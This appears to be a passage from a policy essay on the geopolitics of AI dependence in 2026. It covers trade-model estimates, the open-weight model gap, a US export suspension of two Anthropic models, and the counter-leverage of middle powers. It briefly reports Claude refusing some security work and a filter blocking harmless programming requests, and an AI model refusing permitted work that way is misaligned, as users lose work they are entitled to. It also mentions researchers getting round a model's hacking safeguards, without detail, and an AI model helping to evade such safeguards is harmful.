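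There is also evidence that capability still matters. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles, and concluded that the models could not yet automate that work. Epoch AI's staff study AI and presumably don't resist using it, so the limit was probably the models' capability. Garicano and Saa-Requejo allow for exceptions such as coding, where a developer might learn from its customers' use and get further ahead of its competitors. The extreme case would be a model that improves itself.

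If more of the savings from AI go to local owners as profit, countries that buy AI would also lose less tax revenue, because their governments can tax that profit.

### The OECD's trade model

Filippucci, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Meets Trade*, estimate how much AI could add to incomes in OECD and G20 countries over ten years. They first calculate a productivity gain for each sector of each economy:

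productivity gain = gain per task × share of tasks that AI can speed up × rise in adoption

The gain per task is 30%, based on experiments in work such as coding and customer service. Adoption is the share of businesses that use AI intensively in their core work, currently about 4% on average in the OECD. If AI can speed up half of a sector's tasks and adoption rises by 40 percentage points, productivity in that sector rises by 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.4, or 6%, over the decade.

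The economists then put these gains into a model of trade between 76 economies. Higher productivity lowers prices, so a country benefits from cheaper imports but may lose export sales to competitors whose prices have fallen further. The three main scenarios differ in how fast firms adopt AI and what it can do.

| Scenario | Adoption follows the path of | Assumed AI capability | Extra annual growth in income per head, OECD countries |
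|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | Electricity | Language models of 2023 | 0.03 to 0.4 percentage points |
| Central | Computers and the internet | Language models of 2023, with extra software built on them | 0.1 to 0.95 percentage points |
| Fast | Mobile phones | Same as central | 0.2 to 1.2 percentage points |

An extra 0.95 percentage points of labour productivity growth a year would make incomes about 10% higher after a decade, and an extra 0.1 points would make them about 1% higher. Switzerland and Luxembourg have no frontier developer, but they are near the top of the range, as is the United States. They have large financial and professional sectors, where AI can help with many tasks. Mexico and Colombia are near the bottom, mainly because few of their firms use AI. If every country adopted AI as widely as the United States, the smallest gain would be about 0.7 points a year instead of 0.1.

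Countries that adopt AI slowly also benefit when other countries use it, because their imports become cheaper. Cheaper imports account for up to half of the total gain in Central and Eastern Europe, and more than half in some Latin American countries. Trade might help further if firms learn about AI from their foreign suppliers. Mexico's gain triples if these learning effects are strong, but their assumed strength is only illustrative.

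However, cheaper imports cannot replace adoption at home. Filippucci and colleagues also ran the model with each country in turn using no AI while all the others used it. The median OECD country then gained only about 0.03 points a year, because losing sales to foreign competitors cancelled almost all the benefit of cheaper imports. For Britain, which exports financial services, and Israel, which exports IT services, this loss of competitiveness subtracted about 0.2 points a year. The result supports Leicht's warning about governments that shut out foreign AI.

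The assumed capability is based on language models from 2023 and is far out of date. More capable AI would increase the gains for countries that use it, but also the losses of exporters that don't.

The model also holds the employment rate constant, so it doesn't account for AI putting people out of work. Filippucci and colleagues leave out the production and cost of AI because they expect competition between AI companies to pass the gains on to users as low prices, though they say this assumption may stop being reasonable if strong monopolies emerge. Their results therefore show what buyers could gain if Garicano and Saa-Requejo are right about competition, but are not evidence for that claim.

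### How far behind are open-weight models?

Competition protects buyers only if the alternatives are good enough. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares each major open-weight model with the first publicly available closed model to reach the same score. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. A closed American model had reached its score 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind closed models. These figures may understate the gap, because developers could have had better unreleased models.

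The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) found a longer delay for another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, which it tested in April and put about eight months behind the frontier. DeepSeek's own results suggested about two months. The difference comes largely from the choice of tests. On a well-known software test, DeepSeek's model solved 74% of the tasks and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 81%. On a private software test that CAISI built, they scored 44% and 78%. CAISI's overall ratings imply that GPT-5.5 would solve about 93% of the tasks that DeepSeek's model had an even chance of solving.

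CAISI is part of the US government, which wants American AI to lead. But it committed to its tests in advance, and it reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check that it was running the model properly.

The table also includes estimates from Epoch AI, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), and *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, by Epoch AI researcher Barry.

| What was tested | Date in 2026 | Open-weight model | Delay | Source |
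|---|---|---|---|---|
| General ability | December | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 months | Raschka |
| General ability | January to May | Average of the best models | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| General ability, including private tests | April | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8 months | CAISI |
| Cybersecurity | July | GLM-5.2 | 4 to 7 months | AISI |
| Cybersecurity | October | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months | Barry |

The estimates range from three to eight months and show no steady widening during 2026. AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months for earlier open-weight models. But the gap can change quickly when a new closed model appears. In October, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 55 on an index by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, three points below the leader (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). By early December, it was 11 to 12 points behind the top closed models (EconoTimes, 2026, *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro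 Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level*). Artificial Analysis sometimes changes the tests in this index, which could explain part of the change.

### What buyers pay

Open-weight models are cheaper, but how much cheaper depends on the models compared. *The Kimi K3 Moment* (Bochinski, 2026), a programmer's blog post, gives prices from July, and Willison gives prices for October.

| Date in 2026 | Chinese open-weight model | American closed model | Price ratio | Source |
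|---|---|---|---|---|
| May | MiniMax M2.5, $1.15 | Claude Opus 4.6, $25 | 22 | Garicano and Saa-Requejo |
| July | Kimi K3, $15 | Anthropic's top model, $50 | 3.3 | Bochinski |
| October | Kimi K3.1 Pro, $10 | Claude Opus 5.5, $20 | 2 | Willison |

*Prices are for a million output tokens.*

The ratio of 22 compares a cheap model with a much stronger one, but prices are much closer between models of similar ability. CAISI compared the cost of solving the same problems with DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of about the same ability. DeepSeek's model was cheaper on five of seven tests, and ranged from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive. Kimi K3.1 Pro cost the same as GPT-6.1 Sol, a closed model from OpenAI. Buyers seem to have a choice at each level of ability, much as Garicano and Saa-Requejo argue.

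Many customers still pay extra for the best models. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan et al., 2026) puts Anthropic's annualized revenue at more than $65 billion in August and attributes its rise to coding and similar work. Those customers evidently thought a better model was worth the price, which counts against the claim that extra capability adds little value, at least in software. The paper adds that Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 can now do many of the same tasks. If customers switch to them, or Anthropic has to cut its prices to keep those customers, the argument about competition will look much stronger.

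### Do Chinese companies still publish their best models?

At least one Chinese company, Moonshot, is still releasing open models, although Leicht thought Chinese companies were giving up on them. Moonshot began selling access to Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October 2026 and published the weights on 4 November.

Moonshot may publish its models' weights partly because it lacks compute. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) reports that Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions three days after unveiling Kimi K3 in July because demand exceeded its capacity. Publishing the weights lets other companies run the model on their own machines, so it can reach more users than Moonshot's chips could serve. If Moonshot had plenty of chips, it would have less reason to give away its best models, and the Chinese government could also forbid it from doing so. If it stopped publishing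 them, buyers would still have an American alternative in Ergo, which Amazon published on 1 December, though Ergo's abilities are those of an older model.

A free model doesn't make a country independent either. Kimi K3 is so large that most companies will rent machines to run it. Fireworks, an American company that mainly hosts open-weight models, processes more than 40 trillion tokens a day, according to Cloutier and colleagues. An Italian manufacturer might therefore use a Chinese model like Kimi K3 through an American supplier. It would pay less than for a frontier model, but a US government order to the supplier could still cut off its access.

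### When "good enough" depends on the rival

For ordinary work, a company using a model a few months behind the best may be at little disadvantage. Suppose two exporters each have costs of 100. The best model cuts one exporter's costs to 78, and an older model cuts the other's to 80. The second exporter's costs are then 2.6% higher than the first's. Slightly lower wages or a weaker currency could offset that difference.

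Leicht's reply concerns contests between AI systems, such as cyber defence and financial trading. In these contests, an older model can still lose even if it is better than anything available a year ago. An attacker needs to find only one flaw that the defender has missed. If two funds use AI to interpret the same company report, the one with the faster and more accurate system trades at the good price and the other gets a worse price.

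The evidence from cybersecurity partly supports him. British and American government testers tested Kimi K3 on 41 tasks that require exploiting software flaws. It scored 32.2%, while the top American models averaged 76.2%, according to ThreatCluster's *Scmp Kimi K3 Cyber Capabilities Assessed*. The American models gained the ability to run code of their choice in 20 tasks, and Kimi K3 in none. CAISI warns that its estimate of Kimi K3's overall cyber ability is less certain than its estimates for other models because it comes from this one test.

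Averages can also hide sudden jumps. AISI says that two closed models released in April 2026 brought some of the largest advances in cyber ability it has seen. A country that was six months behind in both March and May could have faced a much greater disadvantage in May.

A country's disadvantage from lacking frontier access also depends on its opponent. Criminals who lack access too can download an open-weight model on the same day as the country's defenders, so neither side has an advantage. Defenders with frontier access would have several months to repair flaws before those criminals could find them with open-weight models. A country without access loses that head start and is also weaker against any state that has the best systems. However, restrictions on a closed model can make it perform worse than an open-weight one. Bochinski cites tests by the security company Semgrep in which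 GLM-5.2 beat Claude, and attributes the result to Claude refusing some of the work.

Nobody has a good estimate of how much of the economy consists of such contests. Some work that looks routine may involve one. The tax authority in Garicano and Saa-Requejo's example faces companies that can use AI to design avoidance schemes, so it may need a better model when those companies get one. Its officials' legal duties would still slow it down.

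### Income and leverage

Even if buyers gain as much as the optimists hope, they may become easier to coerce. Income depends on how much a country gains while it has access to AI. Its leverage depends partly on how much it would lose without that access:

loss from a cut-off = income with the supplier's AI − income with the best fallback + cost of switching

Suppose a country's income would be 100 without AI, and American AI raises it to 110. If its firms can switch to an open-weight model on machines at home and still reach 108, a cut-off costs the country 2 plus the cost of switching, so a threat to withdraw the service would have little force. But suppose the country has no such machines, and its firms have laid off the people who used to do the work. After a cut-off, income might fall to 95 while firms rehire and retrain. That loss of 15 would be larger than the 10 the country gained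 by importing AI.

Competition between suppliers does more to lower prices than to protect a country from losing access. Three American companies that undercut each other can keep AI cheap in Portugal, but the US government could order all of them to stop serving the country. A supplier in another country or a model running on Portuguese machines would offer more protection, even if it were somewhat worse and nobody used it in normal times. Garicano and Saa-Requejo propose a shared open model for middle powers, partly as insurance against rationed access.

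A country can also lose leverage without any threat of a cut-off, as in Leicht's permanent periphery. Leicht compares a country in this position to an eighteenth-century society that kept improving its sailing ships and houses but missed the industrial revolution. Its people would have lived better each decade until their navy had to fight steamships.

Conversely, the CFR article predicts that some countries will gain little from AI overall but keep leverage because they dominate the supply of an input AI requires.

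Several observations over the next few years would help to decide between the two sides.

| What to watch | Would favour the case for buyers | Would favour the dependency scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Open-weight models on private tests | The delay stays at a few months or shrinks | The delay grows, or Chinese companies withhold their best models |
| Prices of frontier models | They fall towards those of open-weight models | They rise and customers stay |
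| Profits | AI developers earn thin margins while firms that use AI earn more | AI developers earn high margins for years |
| Exporters that get new models late | They keep their customers | They lose customers to equally well-run rivals with earlier access |
| Governments that rely on foreign AI | They refuse demands from the supplier's government and keep access or switch easily | They give in, even while incomes rise |

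Only the last row tests leverage directly. Its results will be hard to interpret, because a government that fears losing access may change its policy before anyone makes a public threat.

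## What can an AI power force on a dependent country, and what can that country threaten in return?

For 18 days in June 2026, the US government barred foreigners from using Anthropic's two newest models. This is the closest any event has come to testing what an AI power can do to the countries that depend on it, but it is an imperfect test because the US did not ask those countries for anything.

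### How access closed and reopened

Anthropic released its first Mythos model in April 2026 only to selected American organisations, because the model was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. It later let about 200 institutions in 15 countries use the model to test their systems, according to *US Imposes Unprecedented AI Export Ban*. Claw Times, citing The Wall Street Journal, reports that the White House opposed wider access because of the risk of cyberattacks and a worry that more customers would leave less capacity for government use.

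On 9 June Anthropic released a stronger model in two versions. Mythos 5 went to a few trusted partners to defend computer systems. Fable 5 went on general sale, with safeguards that block most hacking tasks. Researchers at Amazon found a way to make Fable 5 identify software flaws despite the safeguards, and the government learned of their report. An official quoted in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* said the administration first tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release.

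The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June and gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply, according to HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026). It covered foreign nationals everywhere, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone and left its older models running.

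Anthropic disputed the reason for the order. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models could find the same flaws, including Kimi K2.7, a Chinese open-weight model. If so, foreigners cut off by the order could still find those flaws with a model downloaded from China.

The Council on Foreign Relations' *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* reports that some people instead blame Anthropic for sharing a powerful version of one of its models with a South Korean telecoms company without White House permission. Others saw the suspension as a punishment. In February, President Trump had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company refused to let the Pentagon use them for all lawful purposes, according to Kahn (2026), *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*. If that quarrel was the cause, allied governments could have done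 nothing to prevent the suspension.

American organizations regained access first. On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed listed American companies and agencies, including their foreign employees, to use Mythos 5. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 went back on sale worldwide the next day, but Anthropic's international partners were still waiting for Mythos 5.

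OpenAI had a similar but milder experience. At the government's request, it initially offered its new GPT-5.6 models, on 26 June, only to customers whose names it had shared with officials. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that there were about 20. OpenAI released the models generally on 9 July. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI called its cooperation voluntary but said such a process should not become the long-term default.

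The order probably did little direct harm to other countries. Fable 5 had been on sale for three days, so few foreign companies could have reorganised their work around it, and they still had Anthropic's and OpenAI's previous models. The same order would do far more damage if it covered every American model, or if foreign companies had already spent two years reorganising their work around the model it covered.

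### The legal instrument

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which privately notifies one company that it now needs a licence to export something. It regularly sends such letters to companies that sell chips and chip-making equipment to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* calls the breadth of this one unprecedented, because it covered every foreigner in the world.

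The letter's legal basis is doubtful. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that Commerce cited a rule about military intelligence in a few countries, such as Russia and China, to justify a ban that covered everyone from Canadians to Japanese. Commerce also cited a law that allows temporary controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

Anthropic may not be exporting anything when a person in Toronto types a question and gets an answer. The model stays on its server, and the user never sees its weights. The Commerce Department has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside export rules. Under American law, showing a foreigner source code in California can count as an export even though nothing leaves the country. But that requires the release of the technology itself, and reading a model's answers seems quite different from receiving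 the model.

The government's best reply is that a rival can use the model's answers to train a copy of it. This may not be enough, according to the Harvard Law Review, because anyone can, with effort, reverse-engineer a finished program into something like its source code, yet the rules on showing technology to foreigners do not treat the program as source code.

At least one company sued, on 23 June. But Anthropic had complied with the controls within hours, and they ended a week after the suit, so the legal doubts did not help anyone in time. Those doubts may matter more in a longer dispute, but a foreign government that relied on an American court to keep its hospitals' AI running would still depend on the United States.

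### What allied governments did

The dependent countries protested and talked about new rules. The governments of Britain, Canada and Belgium voiced concern, according to SBS Star's *Mythos Export Controls?*, and Alexandra Geese, a German member of the European Parliament, said Washington viewed Europe as an enemy. The French AI and Digital Council's *Dependence Day?* (2026) called the order a step towards making such cut-offs normal.

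The leaders of the G7, a group of seven rich democracies, met in France that week and discussed a "trusted partner" scheme for access to the most advanced models, the Grenada Chronicle reports. A European Commission spokesman said any solution should not discriminate between partners. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* recommends a permanent transatlantic forum for such disputes.

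No ally appears to have threatened to withhold anything in response to the June 2026 suspension, so the episode provides no evidence on whether counter-threats work. Holding back may have been sensible, since the suspension was short and a threat might have prolonged it.

### Access rules since July

The government had promised a voluntary system, and an executive order of 2 June told agencies to design a framework under which developers would show them new models up to 30 days before release. By October the administration had not published the framework. Conner (2026) notes in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders could not tell which models the framework covered, or whether it stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments. A "trusted partner" programme determines which companies get models early, and The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist*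 describes widespread uncertainty about its rules.

Britain soon faced this uncertainty. Its AI Security Institute tests new models for dangerous abilities, often before release, which gives the British government early warning of new methods of attack. In late September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to let American agencies review new models first. The explanation, quoted in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026), was "Because they're American companies". The companies did not object, and Anthropic limited the institute's access to its new Mythos 5.1, according to Kommersant's *США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки* (2026).

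The administration dropped the request about two weeks later, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), citing the Telegraph. Nobody has publicly explained why. British diplomacy may have helped, or American officials may have decided they benefited from the institute's work.

Since 19 November, the newest rule has required exporters to get a licence before sending advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because the US Commerce Department fears that buyers there will pass them on to China. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) exempts companies with American headquarters if they report their shipments. Amazon could therefore equip a data centre in Malaysia without a licence, while a Malaysian competitor would have to apply for one. The rule protects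 American security, if it works, and also steers these countries towards renting computing power from American companies.

The same rule requires a licence for chips in any data centre in the world that supplies a large amount of compute to companies from China or other countries under an American arms embargo. Countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or a worse status under American export rules. This is much closer to coercion than the June order, because Washington specifies what it wants other governments to do and the penalties for refusing.

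### What the company controls and what its government controls

A dependent country deals with an AI company and with the state behind it, and their powers differ.

| Decision | Who makes it | What limited that power in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Prices and usage limits | The company | Competition from other developers |
| Safeguards and use of customers' data | The company, sometimes under government pressure | Customers who could move to another model |
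| Who gets a new model first | The company, then increasingly the government | Unclear, because the rules are unpublished |
| Whether foreigners get a model at all | The Commerce Department | Legal doubts and the cost to American users |
| Who may buy advanced chips | The Commerce Department | Some companies' ability to smuggle or rent chips |

Competition restrained Anthropic, which had planned to remove Fable 5 from its subscriptions and charge for it by use, mainly because it was short of compute. It dropped the plan in July. Willison (2026), in *Claude make Fable 5 permanent*, credits competition from GPT-5.6 Sol, and perhaps from Kimi K3. Foreign customers gained as much from this as American ones.

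Customers had less choice about other terms. Anthropic required users of Fable 5 to let it keep their data for 30 days so that it could detect attempts to get round the safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) acknowledges that this rule had real drawbacks with customers, but they had to accept it or go without the model. After the suspension, Anthropic also added a filter that blocks harmless programming requests more often.

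The US government gained more leverage over Anthropic than over any foreign country, and there is no sign that allies gave up anything. To settle the dispute, Anthropic promised to give officials earlier access to its models, assign staff and compute to government testing, and share threat intelligence. Lutnick said the two sides had worked to ensure the model's "alignment" with American interests, according to Fortune (2026).

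The order also seems to have made later orders less necessary. The government needed a legal letter to stop Anthropic in June. Two weeks later, a request was enough to delay OpenAI, and in September another was enough to restrict Britain's testers. OpenAI might have agreed anyway, since it wanted good relations with the administration, but it also had a strong reason to comply after seeing a competitor lose its best product in an evening.

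Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, argues that power is also moving to the companies, which governments expect to vet users and detect misuse. But a company that must follow a government's list has less power than one that decides for itself who gets access. A foreign country can therefore benefit from a company's goodwill, but that goodwill can't guarantee access.

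The June order also exposed a weakness in the American position. Because Anthropic could not tell foreigners from Americans, the order deprived hundreds of millions of people of a product, including Americans. The harm to Americans makes such a threat hard to repeat, but this protection for foreigners may not last. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises companies to map which of their users are foreign nationals and prepare to block them. Once companies can do that reliably, Washington could cut off one country with little effect on anyone else.

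### China as the other supplier

A country that fears Washington can turn to Chinese AI, and many users already have. On OpenRouter, a platform that developers use to send requests to different models, Chinese open-weight models grew from under 2% of traffic in late 2024 to about 61% of use among the top models in 2026, according to Lawfare. The platform attracts developers who compare models, so the share among all businesses is probably much lower.

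The option of switching to Chinese models is useful even to a country that never switches. War on the Rocks warns that every unpredictable pause in American access pushes companies and governments towards Chinese models, so American officials who want the world to use American AI have a reason not to cut off access lightly.

How much China can offer depends on the product. Beijing can't take back an open-weight model that a country has already downloaded, but it could switch off a service that runs on servers in China as easily as Fable 5 was switched off. Robots and industrial software fall in between, because they keep working but need parts and updates. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* describes China as already formidable in robotics and factory automation, where American companies are less established.

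China's conditions are harder to judge than those of the United States, because China has had no comparable public dispute over access to a model. But it has used other exports as leverage. In 2025 it restricted exports of rare earths and the magnets made from them, and some European car-parts factories stopped production. A government whose ministries relied on a Chinese AI service would have to expect similar treatment in a dispute over Taiwan, for example.

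China can't yet replace American hardware, so a country that adopts Chinese models will usually run them on American-designed chips. The November rule concerns who uses the compute, so a Malaysian data centre could apparently still run a downloaded Chinese model for Malaysian customers. But a Malaysian owner now needs an American licence for its next shipment of chips, and Washington could attach conditions to that licence.

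Chatham House describes full alignment with one superpower, in return for guaranteed access and lower costs, as the most coherent path for many middle powers. This could work for a country that already has few alternatives. For other countries, full alignment is a problem because they can no longer threaten to leave, and that threat was one reason they could expect good treatment.

### What dependent countries could withhold

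Leicht advises countries to develop strengths that AI will make more valuable, because as intelligence gets cheaper, the other things production needs become scarcer. A country that controls one of these bottlenecks could trade it for access to AI. His candidates include chip equipment and manufacturing, industrial data, and robotics.

| What it could withhold | Who could stop the supply | Time an AI power would need to replace it | Main cost of stopping |
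|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch lithography machines | The Dutch government, through export licences | Probably a decade or more | Lost sales, and harm to Taiwan and South Korea |
| Korean memory chips | Two companies, or the government in Seoul | A few years | A large part of South Korea's exports |
| Taiwanese AI chips | TSMC or Taiwan's government | Several years | Taiwan's main industry and perhaps its defence |
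| Industrial data and manufacturing | Many private companies | From no time at all to many years | The companies' own gains from AI |
| Access to the market | National governments or the EU | Little time, while compute is scarce | Lost access to AI, and American tariffs |

*The times are rough estimates, and capable AI could shorten them.*

The Netherlands only partly controls what looks like the strongest source of leverage, ASML's most advanced lithography machines. ASML has no competitor in these machines, which took it about two decades to develop, but the light source comes from a subsidiary in California and the mirrors from Germany, so Washington and Berlin could each stop production too. Most of the machines go to Asia, so a Dutch embargo against the United States would have to stop sales to the Taiwanese and Korean factories that make chips for American companies. This would hurt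 Taiwan and South Korea, two other middle powers, before it hurt the United States.

The Korean companies SK Hynix and Samsung make most of the very fast memory that AI chips need, so South Korea could threaten to withhold it. An American company, Micron, makes most of the rest. Micron couldn't replace the Korean supply quickly, but it would have a strong incentive to expand, and American subsidies could help. South Korea would be giving its main competitor years of guaranteed customers. It also relies on American troops for protection against North Korea, so the dispute might spread beyond chips.

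**Taiwan** could hurt an AI power soonest, by withholding TSMC's chips. Europe 2031 forecasts that world AI capacity will initially grow by a factor of 2.2 a year. If American capacity was growing at that rate and all new chips stopped for a year, the United States would end the year with 1/2.2, or about 45%, of the compute it had planned. But Taiwan is the least likely to make this threat, because it depends on American weapons and support to deter a Chinese invasion. The chips give Washington a reason to defend the island, though that reason may weaken as TSMC builds more factories in Arizona.

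Germany's industrial data and manufacturing capacity give it some leverage over an AI power, but its government can't simply withhold them. The data belong to thousands of companies, many of which want to sell them or use them with American AI. A buyer who has copied the data doesn't need the seller again, so only new data, from factories that keep running and changing, give lasting leverage. Manufacturing capacity is harder to copy, and an AI power that wanted robots or drones quickly might need foreign factories for years.

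**Market access.** Leicht observes that the EU's large market used to make technology companies accept its rules, but that this has started to fail. One explanation is that compute is scarce. If an American company can sell all its capacity elsewhere, it would lose little revenue by leaving Europe, whereas European companies would lose their AI at once. Europe would have more leverage if compute became plentiful and companies had to compete for customers.

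The EU also has a law against economic coercion that lets it restrict another country's goods, services and investment. The law applies when a foreign government uses trade measures to force the EU or a member state to change a policy. The June order did not require such a change, so the EU could hardly have used the law against it. The November rule comes closer to meeting that condition, but Brazil and the four Asian countries in the rule are not EU members.

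### Why counter-threats work slowly

An AI power can cut off a service within hours, but if a country stops delivering chips in return, the chips already in American data centres keep working. A lithography embargo would take even longer to hurt, because factories would keep making chips with the machines they have, at least until they needed spare parts.

Suppose, with invented figures, that losing access to AI costs a country $1 billion a month from the first day. The country retaliates with an embargo that costs the AI power $5 billion a month, but only after a year. At the end of that year, the country has lost $12 billion and the AI power nothing. Their losses become equal after 15 months, at $15 billion each. From then on the AI power has lost more, but the country's government would have to survive more than a year of failing services to reach that point.

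A dependent country's threat is more believable when the country can hold out longer, for example by using a fallback model, and when its counter-measure starts quickly, as refusing to service machines does. The AI power benefits from stockpiling chips and spare parts before a dispute.

A coalition of dependent countries could share the losses and hold out longer than any member could alone. The blogger guywj, in *The Future's Not Set*, summarises a proposal for one that Judith Dada made in The Economist after the June suspension. The Netherlands, South Korea and Japan would contribute their positions in the chip supply chain, Canada and Norway energy, Germany industrial data, and Britain talent and security expertise.

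Each member of the coalition would also be tempted to leave. If Washington offered South Korea full access in return for continued memory sales, Seoul would get what it wanted and the others would lose part of their threat. Leicht warns in *The Moonshot* that any member dropping out would further destabilise an already unstable coalition. The United States is meanwhile building its own group of partners. In November it and eight other governments agreed to protect AI technology and supply networks from risks involving China, according to EconoTimes' *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord* (2026). A government that belongs to such a group will find it harder to use the same supplies against Washington.

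### Leicht and Caffarra

Leicht would have dependent countries use these assets mostly as something to offer. He treats a country's strength as roughly its industrial capacity multiplied by the boost from its AI. If China has an industrial capacity of 2 and the United States has 1, American AI has to multiply output twice as much as Chinese AI for the United States to draw level. If allies add 0.6 to the American side, it has to multiply output only 1.25 times as much. An American government in a close race with China would therefore have a reason to supply its allies with AI even if none of them threatened an embargo.

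Forethought's *How can the middle powers avoid getting trounced* takes a similar view, and adds that middle powers should insist on the same commercial terms that American companies get. The argument depends on the race between the United States and China staying close. If the United States pulled far ahead, or made peace with China, it would need its allies' factories less.

Caffarra, a competition economist, attacks a later version of Leicht's plan. As she describes it, European manufacturers would form joint ventures with American AI companies, with the Europeans providing data and expertise and the Americans providing the models. Governments would encourage this with subsidies and looser rules on industrial data, and Europe would host data centres for the Americans. Because each side would need the other, neither could take everything.

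She replies that this leaves out who controls the combined system once the factory and the model depend on each other. She thinks Europe has already lost that contest in cloud computing and would lose it again inside its factories. She calls the result "more dependency, moved down a level from the cloud into the factory." She wants Europe to build its own computing and software instead.

The disagreement is largely about which side could do without the other after a few years. Suppose a German toolmaker gives an American developer ten years of records from its machines, and the developer trains a model that runs the toolmaker's factories. If the toolmaker keeps the trained model on its own computers and can move its data to another developer, it is still in a good position. If the developer keeps the model on its own servers and it works just as well for an American rival, the toolmaker has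 given away its advantage and has to pay to use the model. A contract could secure the first outcome, but a medium-sized company may not be able to get those terms from a developer with many other customers.

Caffarra's case is weaker where she treats capture as nearly certain. Anthropic's retreat over subscriptions shows that a developer can't always impose the terms it wants, and several developers would compete for a partner as valuable as German industry. She also asks who funds Leicht's side of the debate, which is a fair question but doesn't show that the argument is wrong.

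The June suspension supports her argument, but for a reason that her focus on companies leaves out. An American developer can promise a German partner access for twenty years, but it can't promise that the Commerce Department will allow that access. Leicht could answer that a joint venture gives the developer a lot to lose, so it would lobby hard against a cut-off. Anthropic did get the June order reversed in 18 days, but only by accepting conditions that the US government wanted.

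Leicht urges governments to bargain early, because the terms will get worse as AI becomes more important. Settling the terms before sharing industrial data also preserves leverage, because a manufacturer can't threaten to withhold records it has already handed over.

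## Do governments or citizens lose leverage first?

A government that settles terms with an AI power early, as Leicht advises, can bargain for its citizens or only for itself. The choice depends partly on whether the government still needs its citizens when the talks begin.

Few writers directly address whether governments or citizens lose leverage first. Those who study middle powers mostly ask how governments lose leverage abroad, and those who study disempowerment ask how citizens lose it at home. Combining the two gives three possible sequences: the government loses leverage first, its citizens do, or both lose it at once. One essay argues for something close to the third. The other two are reconstructed from arguments made for other purposes.

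### The government loses first

Suppose a democracy's companies and ministries come to rely on American AI, while most adults still have jobs and pay tax on their wages. The government plans a tax on AI services but drops it when Washington objects, because keeping it could bring tariffs or delay the country's access to new models. The opposition campaigns on bringing the tax back and wins the next election, but it also drops the tax when Washington objects again.

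Canada had a mild version of this experience in June 2025, when its government withdrew its digital services tax after President Trump broke off trade talks over it. The government had won an election two months earlier, partly by promising to stand up to Trump. His threat concerned trade, but an AI power could also threaten to cut off access to its AI, as the June 2026 suspension showed.

Elections in a country without frontier AI would still decide a lot, including what schools teach and how courts treat offenders. They would decide less about taxes on foreign companies, rules for AI or relations with China, because the foreign AI power has its own views on these and can penalize a government that disagrees. Over time, they might also decide less about pensions, if the government could not tax the growing part of the economy.

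Citizens would keep their leverage over the government for a while, and might gain some. A government that can't tax foreign AI companies depends more on taxing domestic wages and spending, so a general strike would threaten it more. But it might not be able to meet the strikers' demands.

Voters can strengthen or weaken their government's bargaining position with a foreign power. A prime minister can refuse a demand more convincingly if everyone knows her parliament would vote it down. But if the foreign power cut off AI services and hospitals could no longer book operations, voters might turn on her within weeks. Few would notice if she dropped a tax to meet the demand, so she would have a strong reason to give in.

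### Citizens lose first

A ruler can also get from abroad what citizens used to supply. Money from a foreign patron makes a tax strike less dangerous to him. Foreign policing tools help him stop protests before they grow, and administrative AI keeps ministries running when clerks strike. If he can offer minerals, a military base or votes at the United Nations in return, he might keep considerable leverage abroad.

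The loss of leverage may start with policing. Abungu and colleagues expect repressive governments to use AI agents that watch dissidents around the clock, block what they publish and send them personalised threats. Armed AI systems would also be less likely than soldiers to overthrow a ruler who could control them. The researchers think citizens of poorer countries have fewer defences. Many of these countries have no data-protection law or struggle to enforce one, their courts are often corrupt, and governments have co-opted many of the civic groups that might object or left them short of resources. Critics have already warned about AI surveillance of journalists, activists and politicians in Uganda and Zimbabwe.

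The same purchase can weaken the government that makes it. Modern Diplomacy's *Caught in the AI crossfire* (2026) describes a hypothetical Latin American government that buys cameras, facial recognition and crime-prediction software on credit from a Chinese or Western consortium. When civic groups ask how often the system accuses the wrong people, officials learn that the code is a trade secret. They can't easily challenge the supplier, because doing so would risk the financing, technical support and future updates. Residents lose oversight of their police, and the government loses some of its freedom to change policing policy. The scenario requires no AI more advanced than what was on sale in 2026.

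### Would AI-enabled coups come first in developing countries?

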